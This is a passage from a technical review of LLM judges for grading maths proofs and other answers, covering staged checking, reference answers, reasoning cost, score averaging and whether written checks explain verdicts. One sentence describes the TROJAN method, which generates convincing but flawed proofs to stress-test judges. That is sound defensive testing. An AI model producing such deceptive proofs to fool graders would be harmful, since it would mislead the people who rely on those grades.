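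Both changes lowered every judge's scores, which helped the judges that had been too generous but hurt o3, whose scores had been about right. The second stage may therefore help mostly by making judges stricter, which a developer could also do with a sentence in the prompt. A three-stage version, in which the judge criticised its own assessment before giving a final score, barely helped o3 and slightly hurt o4-mini.

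In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026), six recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded about 28 students' answers to a seven-question discrete mathematics exam. The judges graded too harshly when the prompt demanded explicit evidence and complete justification. A more liberal prompt, which gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation, reduced the error for all six. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the total exam score fell from 12.66 to 8.00 points, but its totals ordered the students less well, and their correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. Sapkota and Murshed wrote the liberal prompt after seeing that preliminary grading was too severe, so it might do worse on another exam.

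Human graders don't always agree closely enough to give LLM judges a clear standard to match. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) compared five workflows on 65 solutions to first-year exercises, some with deliberate mistakes. Two human graders gave the same mark out of 5 only 32% of the time, and the correlation between their marks was 0.49.

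Each workflow produced written feedback, and five other models, most of them small, turned it into marks. Gohr and colleagues ranked the workflows by the lowest of the five correlations with the reconciled human marks, reasoning that good feedback should be hard to misread. Four of the top five combinations of workflow and model first wrote a marking scheme for the question. The best, which used GPT-4.1, had a correlation of 0.57. But a prompt containing only the question and the student's solution came fourth, with a correlation of 0.52 using GPT-4o.

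The choice of marking model often mattered more than the workflow. With GPT-4o, correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.55 for the simple prompt and from 0.49 to 0.69 for the marking-scheme workflow. Under another workflow, correlations for GPT-5's feedback ranged from 0.04 to 0.55, depending on which model read it. Gohr and colleagues developed their prompts with GPT-4o on about half of the same questions. There were too few solutions and too much human disagreement to tell which of the good workflows is best, although the experiment is enough to identify a bad one.

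### Rewriting the proof before checking it

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean because every step has one exact meaning and states what it depends on. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar structure but keeps the proof in ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with premises, a conclusion and the argument connecting them. The judge checks each module separately, assuming any earlier results the module uses are correct. A final model call collects the objections, discards trivial ones and matches the rest to steps in the original proof.

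In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set could not contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later argument treated this as meaning that all the nonzero members had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, the two statements may be pages apart and sound alike. In the rewritten version, the earlier result appeared next to the argument that misused it, and the judge caught the error.

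Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with a direct judge on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written competition proofs with every step labelled correct or incorrect. The direct judge read the whole proof, already split into steps, and listed the steps it judged incorrect. Both methods used GPT-5.4 mini and ran eight times, and a step counted as flagged if any run flagged it. Both found around 90% of the incorrect steps, but the rewriting method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.

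This is better evidence for staging than a higher F1 score, because a judge that had only become stricter would also flag more correct steps as wrong. The advantage is less clear for verdicts on whole proofs, where the rewriting method caught more flawed proofs but its rejections were not consistently more reliable than the direct judge's.

Rewriting the proof seems to help even without the separate checks. Grading the whole rewritten proof in a single call worked better than direct judging, though worse than the full method. Checking the steps in separate calls without rewriting them also did worse than the full method. So the benefit comes at least partly from stating the premises explicitly. However, rewriting can introduce errors, and an optional stage compares the new version with the original and repairs any differences.

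Research papers are much harder to check. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors, although rewriting found more of them and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. Some of those unmatched objections may be right, since authors don't necessarily know about every error in their papers.

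A judge can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, and a count of correct verdicts would treat that as a success. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) therefore includes a test of whether judges can locate and explain the error, using proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the related problem of flawed proofs that look convincing. Its TROJAN method uses repeated self-criticism to produce many such deceptive proofs, so developers can test judges on harder cases than ordinary mistakes.

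### Judging problems that the judge can't solve

A judge can make little use of an instruction to compare each step with a correct solution if it has no correct solution and can't find one. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and another 40 maths and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models then acted as judges, so the researchers knew from the experts' marks which questions each judge could answer itself.

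The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when three of the judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
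| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. On questions GPT-4o got wrong, a human reference raised its kappa from 0.30 to 0.83, so the lack of a correct answer probably explains most of the gap, though these questions may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

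As the column for the judge's own answer shows, telling the judge to solve the problem first improved agreement for all five judges when that answer was right. When it was wrong, agreement fell or stayed the same. The effect was less consistent when the judges marked single answers instead of choosing from a pair. The instruction is therefore good for problems the judge can solve but risky for harder ones.

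A wrong reference from any source can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given human references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. Their average kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. Errors in references are easy to overlook. Of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

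A bad marking scheme can do the same damage. Gohr and colleagues gave their system a puzzle about an immortal population in which each person may have at most two children and a catastrophe kills 90% of people whenever the population reaches ten billion. Births are random, so eventually one sex has nobody left who may still have a child, and growth stops for good. The solution under review wrongly assumed steady growth. With GPT-4.1, the system wrote a marking scheme that required both a stable population and repeated catastrophes, and its feedback was confused in the same way. With GPT-5, the feedback suggested detailed improvements to the steady-growth calculation but did not point out that the whole approach was wrong.

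The gains from staged methods show that instructions can sometimes help with problems that seem beyond a judge's knowledge. ParaStepVerifier gave its judges no reference solution, and its list of error types contained no information about the problem being judged. If the higher scores reflect more than strictness, the judges already had some ability that they didn't use with the plain prompt. The results on Hard2Verify support this more clearly, because rewriting reduced false alarms without any outside solution.

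Finding a false step can take less knowledge than solving the problem. A judge can reject the last step of the proof about $n^3 - n$ by trying the number 12, even if it can't prove the theorem. But it can't judge how close the proof is to complete without knowing what a complete proof requires. This may be why references and marking schemes helped a lot with partial scores but little with verdicts of correct or incorrect.

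Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 as a judge on 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project that collects problems from mathematicians' own research. No frontier model could solve these problems when the project released them, although expert referees considered three of the 16 proofs essentially flawless. In a single run, the direct judge found 54% of the 24 errors the referees had reported, and the rewriting method found 66%. That is a difference of about three errors, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. About 77% of the objections were valid with either method, so both judges clearly found real faults in the proofs.

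Both also had instructions to search the web for cited definitions, check that the proof used cited results correctly, and look for counterexamples. A prompt can't include everything a judge might need to know, so these instructions let the judges find information elsewhere.

A model that can solve a problem doesn't necessarily grade solutions well. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, was only 50% accurate at grading IMO proofs.

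None of the studies of staged methods separated the problems the judge could solve from those it couldn't, so it remains unclear how much staging helps when the judge can't solve the problem itself. A developer can separate them by having the judge attempt each problem and having a person check the results. A verified reference solution is most worth obtaining for the problems the judge gets wrong.

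## Reasoning length, cost and the model's own reasoning

A judge given a reference solution or marking scheme still has to work through the answer, which uses tokens. Criteria can raise or lower the number it uses. Asking for a line on each step produces a longer reply than asking for only a verdict. A checklist question that already contains the solution, such as RocketEval's question about the date, saves the judge from working it out. A fixed order of checks can also let the judge stop early, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff's long prompt does when the final answer is wrong.

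### Input, visible text and hidden reasoning

A judge reads input tokens, which include the criteria and the answer, and writes visible output, such as its checks and verdict. A reasoning model also generates hidden reasoning tokens, which providers bill as output. An instruction to reply with one word limits only the visible output.

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, adding 400 tokens of criteria to each of 1,000 calls costs $1, while having the judge write 400 more tokens in each call costs $6.

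Criteria that stay the same from call to call can cost even less, because some providers store the opening of a prompt and charge less when a later call starts with the same text. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment with separate calls for each criterion, this discount cut the bill for GPT-5.6 Luna from $3.45 to $1.84. The discount covers only the text before the point where two prompts differ, so fixed criteria should come before the answer. A developer who makes several calls about the same answer could instead put the answer first and the criterion last. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the criterion first, so the discount almost never covered the answer's text.

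The table shows the average number of tokens per criterion in that experiment, calculated from the totals for 5,003 answer-criterion pairs.

| Judge | Calls | Input | Visible output | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | One per criterion | 2,411 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | One for the whole list | 776 | 64 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | One per criterion | 2,193 | 63 | 596 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | One for the whole list | 740 | 75 | 391 |
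| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | One per criterion | 2,247 | 62 | 789 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | One for the whole list | 733 | 66 | 521 |

The three judges' visible replies are about equally long, but with separate calls DeepSeek generated almost eight times as much hidden reasoning as Luna. Even for Luna, output made up 56% of the cost with separate calls, though it was only 7% of the tokens. Putting the whole list of criteria in one call made each prompt about 1.6 times as long, but the judges reasoned less about each criterion.

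Few studies directly measure how output length differs between free-form and criteria prompts. The best clues come from experiments on accuracy. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, estimated the computation that small judges spent on generating output. For their largest judge, with its built-in reasoning turned off, adding a rubric raised that computation by 16% to 30%, depending on the type of question. Lail's published costs imply that GPT-5.4's explanations averaged about 126 tokens and grew by roughly 7 tokens when one sentence of criteria was added to the prompt.

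Both figures come from judges with built-in reasoning turned off. Little is therefore known about how criteria change the length of current models' hidden reasoning, which is often the biggest part of the bill. A developer can measure this by having the judge evaluate the same few dozen answers under both prompts and comparing the token counts the provider reports.

### Reasoning before and after the verdict

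A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text that precedes it. Let $z$ be the prompt, $r$ the written reasoning and $v$ the verdict. If the reasoning comes first, the judge draws its verdict from

$$P(v \mid z, r)$$

If the verdict comes first, the judge draws it from $P(v \mid z)$ and then writes the reasoning from $P(r \mid z, v)$. The reasoning can explain or contradict the verdict but can't change it, so checks that should influence the verdict must come before it.

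Chiang and Lee's finding that ChatGPT gave better ratings even when it explained them afterwards is compatible with this, because the request for an explanation was in the prompt, $z$, which the model processed before it produced a rating. The request could therefore change the rating even though the explanation came too late to do so.

The order of the visible reply matters less for a reasoning model, because it can work through the criteria in its hidden reasoning first, even if the prompt asks for the verdict at the start of the reply. A list of checks after the verdict then helps only someone who reads it, so a developer who won't read it can save money by leaving it out. If built-in reasoning is off, the visible text before the verdict is the only place where the judge can write out its work.

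### A rubric compared with built-in reasoning

Jayarao and colleagues tested how much a rubric can make up for missing reasoning. As judges, they used Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, whose built-in reasoning can be turned on or off. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and chose the better answer. The questions came from RewardBench, a benchmark whose four categories include Chat Hard, which has pairs that are difficult to tell apart, and Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code.

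The plain prompt contained only the question and the two answers. With reasoning off, the researchers also tried adding a rubric, a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or examples with correct verdicts, and combining three verdicts on the same pair. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy and its computation relative to the plain prompt, averaged over the four categories.

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
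|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| Three verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| Built-in reasoning, plain prompt | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Built-in reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 4.9 for the rubric. The gap was largest in the Reasoning category. Under the mathematics rubric, the judge must penalise arithmetic slips and unjustified leaps, but it can't reliably find them if it answers without working through the steps. The rubric also raised the share of replies without a usable verdict in the Reasoning category from 0.7% to 3.4%, which may hide a small benefit. The reference answer helped more because it left the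 judge less to work out.

Safety was the exception, because the rubric raised accuracy there by 11 points and built-in reasoning raised it by only 3.5. The rubric raised the 1.7B model's accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5%, while reasoning made no difference. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this difference to the nature of the task, since whether a chatbot should refuse a request depends on the developer's policy, which a model can't work out by thinking harder. However, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.0% with the rubric.

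The safety rubrics also gave the judge more information than a developer normally could. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark. The rubric for dangerous requests listed refusal as the correct behaviour, and the rubric for harmless requests that only look dangerous required the answer to help. When one answer refuses and the other complies, the rubric nearly decides the verdict. A deployed judge would first have to work out whether the request was dangerous, so 95.3% is probably too optimistic for a general safety rubric.

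Computation is also a poor guide to price. Built-in reasoning used 1.5 to 2.5 times as much total computation as the plain prompt, while the rubric used 1.2 to 1.3 times as much. The increase from reasoning looks modest because the judges' input was much longer than their output. Computation for output alone rose by a factor of 3.6 to 7.3. If output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens, as they do for GPT-5.4, reasoning would multiply the bill by roughly 2.5 to 5, while the rubric would still add only 20% to 30%. The seven examples, whose computation looked very high, would multiply the bill by about 4 to 6, or less with a discount for repeated input.

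Jayarao and colleagues report results for built-in reasoning only with the plain prompt, so they don't show how it performs with a rubric, which is what a developer would most like to know. The two might complement each other, since the model could use its reasoning to check each criterion in the rubric. Their gains might also overlap on Chat Hard, where each helped on its own.

### Reasoning when the criteria are clear

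Yamauchi and colleagues tested criteria and reasoning together, asking for reasoning steps in the prompt rather than using built-in reasoning. Written reasoning added almost nothing to agreement with human scores once the prompt included criteria, as the earlier table of GPT-4o's correlations shows. The researchers also measured how consistent GPT-4o's scores were when it judged the same answer five times. The next table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all the scores agree and 0 when they are random. BiGGen Bench has criteria written by people for nine kinds of task. EvalBiasBench tests judges on correct and biased answers, with criteria written by GPT-4o.

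| Prompt contents | BiGGen Bench, score only | BiGGen Bench, reasoning first | EvalBiasBench, score only | EvalBiasBench, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.855 | 0.865 |
| Reference answer, no criteria | 0.818 | 0.909 | 0.856 | 0.839 |
| Criteria, no reference answer | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Neither | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.650 | 0.811 |

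Criteria were enough to keep scores steady without reasoning on BiGGen Bench, but not on EvalBiasBench, where scores varied much more without reasoning unless the judge also had a reference answer. Clear criteria can therefore replace written reasoning in some tasks, but not all. Yamauchi and colleagues don't report how well the EvalBiasBench scores correlated with human scores, so it is unclear whether reasoning also made them more accurate.

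Criteria can also require more work than the judge's reasoning settings allow. Fox and colleagues ran the same judge prompt, which an automatic search had written for checking clinical notes, on 151 pairs of notes under two settings. The judge scored 54.6% with reasoning off and a limit of 1,024 tokens, and 66.9% with high reasoning effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens. Guessing would score 50%. The search had tested all its candidate prompts with reasoning off, so it may have discarded good instructions that the judge had no room to carry out. Developers should test a staged prompt with the reasoning setting they plan to use.

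*RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges of instruction following, reports that judging each criterion separately with reasoning was more reliable, but more expensive, than judging the whole list at once without reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch found little benefit from judging each criterion in a separate call, perhaps because their judges reasoned either way.

More reasoning stops helping at some point. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared two reasoning settings for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 proofs. At the default setting, the model used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof, and its pass/fail verdicts matched the reference grades for 84.0% of proofs. At the high setting, it used about 10,400 tokens per proof and matched the grades exactly as often, while the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, but as many became wrong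 as became right. For GPT-OSS-120B, tested on a different sample, agreement rose from 72% at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at the highest.

In these experiments, the large gains came from judges that started with little or no reasoning. Raising the effort from default to high did little, as Rao and Callison-Burch also found. Lowering it did not reduce the accuracy of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges when they had a reference answer. The tasks and models differ, so this is only a rough pattern. Still, it is reasonable to start with built-in reasoning at its default setting, then try a lower one and see whether accuracy falls.

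Reasoning on every item also wastes tokens on the easy ones. In Jayarao and colleagues' ordinary Chat category, the judge got 93.4% of pairs right both with and without reasoning. On Chat Hard, it got 22.5% right only with reasoning and 4.0% right only without it. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) recommends using reasoning selectively. It also reports that choosing between the two modes helps less as judges get larger, because large judges already do better than small ones without reasoning.

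It is hard to know in advance which items need more work. Jwa and colleagues used disagreement between the two answer orders as a signal, with good results. Lail tried the spread of a cheap model's scores, but it correlated only weakly with correctness (−0.13). Using this spread to decide how often to call the expensive model gave 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while averaging eight scores from the cheap model gave 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost.

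### Averaging several scores

Another way to use more output tokens is to ask for the same judgement several times. Lail, of Composo AI, which sells evaluation tools, compared this with adding criteria. The main judge was GPT-5.4 with built-in reasoning off, but the prompt asked for a short explanation before each score. It scored answers from 1 to 10 on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each example has four answers, and the judge was right only if it scored the best answer above all the others, with no tie for first.

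The baseline prompt listed general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The criteria version added one sentence for each category of question. For mathematics, the added instruction was to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. Lail finalized these sentences before running any experiments, so the results couldn't influence the wording.

| Judge | Scores per answer | Added criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
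|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | No | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |

The added sentence raised accuracy by 3.0 points at almost no extra cost. Mathematics improved most, from 61.2% to 73.2%, while accuracy on questions with precise formatting requirements fell from 34.0% to 32.1%, which could be chance. Averaging eight scores gained 9.8 points at five times the cost, rather than eight times, because the judge generated all eight replies from one copy of the input. Averaging three scores reached 78.4%, about two-thirds of the gain from eight, at roughly 2.1 times the baseline cost at the same prices.

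Much of the gain from averaging probably came from breaking ties. Lail counted every tie as an error, and averaging reduced the number of ties from 353 to 77. If every tie were between the best answer and one other, and a coin toss decided it, the single-score judge would be right about 82% of the time and the eight-score judge about 84%. That is the most favourable case for the single score, since some ties surely left out the best answer, but it shows how much the 9.8-point gain depends on counting ties as errors. A developer who needs only a pass or fail verdict for each answer may gain far less from averaging.

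Jayarao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their judges chose between two answers, so there were no tied scores to break, and combining three verdicts raised the 4B model's average accuracy by only 0.9 points. Yamauchi and colleagues also found that the method of combining scores matters. When GPT-4o was given criteria and a reference answer, its correlation with human scores was 0.635 for a single score, 0.647 for the most common of five scores and 0.666 for their mean. A mean of 4.4 reflects a split between 4 and 5 that the most common score discards.

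Averaging also can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. If answer $i$ gets an average score of $\mu_i$ over many attempts and single scores vary around it with variance $\sigma^2$, then the mean of $k$ independent scores has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_i) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

More samples bring the result closer to $\mu_i$, but if the judge tends to overrate an answer, $\mu_i$ is too high. A better criterion can change $\mu_i$, which may be why the added sentence still gained 2.1 points with eight scores. Showing the judge a previously scored bad answer also gained 2.1 points with one score, but only 0.2 with eight, so it may mostly have reduced noise. However, differences of this size are close to the margin of error.

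For a developer on a budget, the best setup in the table may be GPT-5.4 mini with eight scores and the added criterion, which matched eight scores from the full model at about a quarter of the cost. Lail tested only one family of models on one benchmark of mostly short texts, so the exact gains may differ for other models or texts.

Lail also left built-in reasoning for later work, which is the most important missing comparison. The seven extra explanations total about 880 tokens per answer. One call could use that many tokens for built-in reasoning, more than Gemini or DeepSeek used per criterion in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment. With Jayarao and colleagues' small judge, reasoning worked far better than combining three verdicts and used less computation. Nobody seems to have compared the two using equal computation for a strong judge with clear criteria.

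### Prescribed steps outside judging

An experiment on planning shows that telling a model how to reason can improve its written reasoning without clearly improving its decisions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had models choose experiments to identify the mechanism of a simulated chemical reaction. Each of 200 reactions followed one of 20 known mechanisms. The model picked the starting concentrations for up to five experiments, and after each one, software showed how well every mechanism fitted the data. The model succeeded if the true mechanism fitted best at the end.

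The standard prompt gave only general aims, such as choosing informative experiments. A second prompt prescribed four steps:

1. State which mechanisms are still plausible.
2. Identify the differences between the leading ones.
3. Design an experiment that tests those differences.
4. Predict what each mechanism would produce.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 then judged the written reasoning on each step.

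With the four-step prompt, scores for prediction rose for all nine models tested, while success rates fell for seven of them. The changes in success rate ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and all nine 95% confidence intervals included zero. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate, for example, fell from 52.0% to 46.5%, and the interval for that change ran from −13.5 to +3.0 points. Intervals this wide are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

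The higher prediction scores are not very surprising, because the four-step prompt asked for much of what the judges rewarded. It told the models to give specific predictions for each mechanism and avoid vague ones such as "the rate should change". Experiment design scores changed less, rising for some models and falling for others. Under the four-step prompt, models with higher design scores had higher success rates (rank correlation 0.97), while the link between prediction scores and success was uncertain. The prompt therefore mostly improved the predictions, which may matter less than the design for choosing a good experiment.

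A judge with a list of checks has a narrower job than a model that must invent an experiment, but the same thing could happen with a criteria prompt that asks for detailed checks. The judge may write more specific comments on every step and still accept the same wrong answers, so a developer should measure the effect on verdicts before paying for the extra text.

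## Whether the written checks explain the verdict

People often call a judge interpretable if it writes out its checks, but they can mean three different things by that. Suppose a judge marks the $80 answer incorrect and writes that the last step subtracts $20 instead of 20% of the new price.

- A reader can follow the judge's reply.
- The reply locates the fault, because the answer really does go wrong at that step.
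- The written check produced the verdict, so the judge would have accepted the answer if that step had been valid.

Criteria prompts clearly help with the first, since a list of short replies is easier to follow than a bare verdict or a long paragraph. Either of the other two can hold without the other. A judge could point to the step that contains the error but have rejected the answer for its clumsy wording. It could also reject an answer because of a valid step that it marked as invalid, so the check would explain the verdict but the fault wouldn't exist.

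### Locating the fault

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) directly tests whether a judge identifies the right step in a response when it checks a criterion. GPT-OSS-20B checked 664 rubric items on 100 model responses. For each item, it decided whether the response met the criterion and named the step most closely connected with it. Two of the paper's authors did the same by hand.

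The judge and the humans agreed on 89.3% of the yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.76. When both named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. The second figure covers criteria that the response satisfied as well as faults, and it leaves out cases where either side named no step. It still suggests that a developer can use the named step to decide where to look first, but should expect it to be wrong fairly often.

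Agreement is probably lower when the fault is an omission, because there is no faulty step to point to. In DeLucia and colleagues' study, for example, judges and clinicians often had different reasons for calling the same medical answer incomplete.

### Predicting the verdict from the criterion scores

If the stated criteria determine the verdict, it should be possible to predict the verdict from the judge's own scores on them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the degree to which this works schematic adherence. Let $o_i$ be the judge's overall verdict on answer $i$, expressed as a number, and let $\hat{o}_i$ be the best prediction from its criterion scores. If $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict, schematic adherence is

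$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

This is the share of the variation in verdicts that the criterion scores explain. A value of 1 means the scores predict every verdict exactly, and 0 means they predict no better than the average verdict does.

Suppose two judges each score eight answers on correctness and style, then give each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. In this invented example, two answers receive each combination of correctness and style scores.

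| Correctness, style | Judge C's overall scores | Judge D's overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 3 |
| 4, 2 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 2 |
| 2, 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| 2, 2 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 |

Judge C's overall score is always 1.5 times correctness plus 0.5 times style, minus 3, so its $R^2$ is 1. For Judge D, the best prediction is the average of the two criterion scores, which is off by one point every time. The squared errors add up to 8 and the squared distances from the average verdict add up to 12, so $R^2 = 1 - 8/12 = 0.33$. No formula could do better, because Judge D gives different verdicts to answers with identical criterion scores.

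Feuer and colleagues measured how well a judge's scores on separate criteria explain its overall verdict, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. In a single reply, the judge compared each response with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. They fitted two formulas to predict the verdict from the five scores, a weighted sum and a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and kept the higher $R^2$.

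| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

This is the source of the 0.10 to 0.74 range that later work repeats. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) treats the unexplained part as a bias and adds random noise to the judge's scores to limit the bias's influence. The original figures don't support going as far as calling the unexplained part a bias.

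### What a low value proves

A low value means that a reader can't reconstruct the verdicts from the criterion scores with one formula, which is a serious problem for a developer who wants to tell users why their answers failed. The judge may still have followed its instructions.

One reason is that the prompt told the judge to consider how much each criterion should count for the task. Suppose a judge's verdict is the correctness score for every maths answer and the style score for every poem. With one maths answer and one poem for each combination in the table above, the pooled $R^2$ would be only 0.5, although the judge followed the instruction perfectly. Fitting separate weights for each type of question would avoid this problem.

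However, Feuer and colleagues also found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If the scores agree that closely on individual answers, every weighted average of them comes out about the same, so reweighting can't explain much.

Missing data may also lower adherence. When the researchers' program couldn't extract a score from a judge's reply, it recorded "no preference". This happened with only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores, but with 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's, depending on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1-32B had the lowest adherence of the judges and also the most scores filled in this way. Randomness could lower adherence too, as could a fault that none of the five criteria covers.

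A high $R^2$ also doesn't prove that the criteria produced the verdict. A judge could form an overall impression of an answer, then score every criterion to match it, and then give a matching verdict. Its $R^2$ would be close to 1 even though the separate checks had no effect on the verdict.

All four judges are old, so the range isn't a reliable estimate for current models. Newer work suggests the problem persists. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels but kept the description of each level the same. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would choose the same levels as before. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement with the original scores was no higher than agreement between two ordinary runs of the same judge, and it was often lower. The numbers therefore influenced the scores to some extent.

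### The halo effect

The halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the score on each criterion, was a known problem in human raters long before LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch cite research on it from as early as 1920.

High correlations between scores on different criteria aren't enough to show a halo, since good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the criterion's difficulty. The difference between the actual and predicted score is the residual, and the halo measure is the average correlation between residuals on different criteria. Residuals correlate if, for example, a judge that scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted tends to do the same for its argument.

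Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges, including several versions of Claude, scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five official competencies. The judges' halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The human baseline, taken from trained raters of two sets of English essays, averaged 0.15. The judges exceeded the preset threshold for having more halo than humans by only 0.016.

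That comparison used different essays, languages and criteria for the judges and the humans. The result reversed when Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed both groups together.

| English essay set | Judges' halo, range | Judges' halo, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

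No judge showed more halo than the more affected human rater on either set. But the human figures had also changed a lot from the range of 0.00 to 0.26 that Sunkavalli found when analysing the same raters without the judges. The measure evidently depends so much on the set-up that halo figures from different studies can't be compared.

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and that seems right. The second comparison is fairer, but it wasn't part of the original plan, and Sunkavalli acknowledges that a different first result might not have prompted it. The audit does show that halo varies a lot between judges, so a developer who needs separate scores should measure it.

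It also tested scoring each competency in a separate call as a remedy. The median halo of six cheaper judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This too was an unplanned analysis, but the drop is large. The result is consistent with Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that separate calls are rarely more accurate, because scores can become less dependent on each other without getting closer to the human ones. Separate calls are therefore most worth paying for when someone will use the individual scores, for example to tell a student what to practise.

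### Explanations that match the verdict

A developer can also check whether the judge's written critique supports its verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the response, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and decide whether the critique justified the verdict. For instance, the critique and verdict were inconsistent if the judge wrote that a required part was missing but marked the criterion as met.

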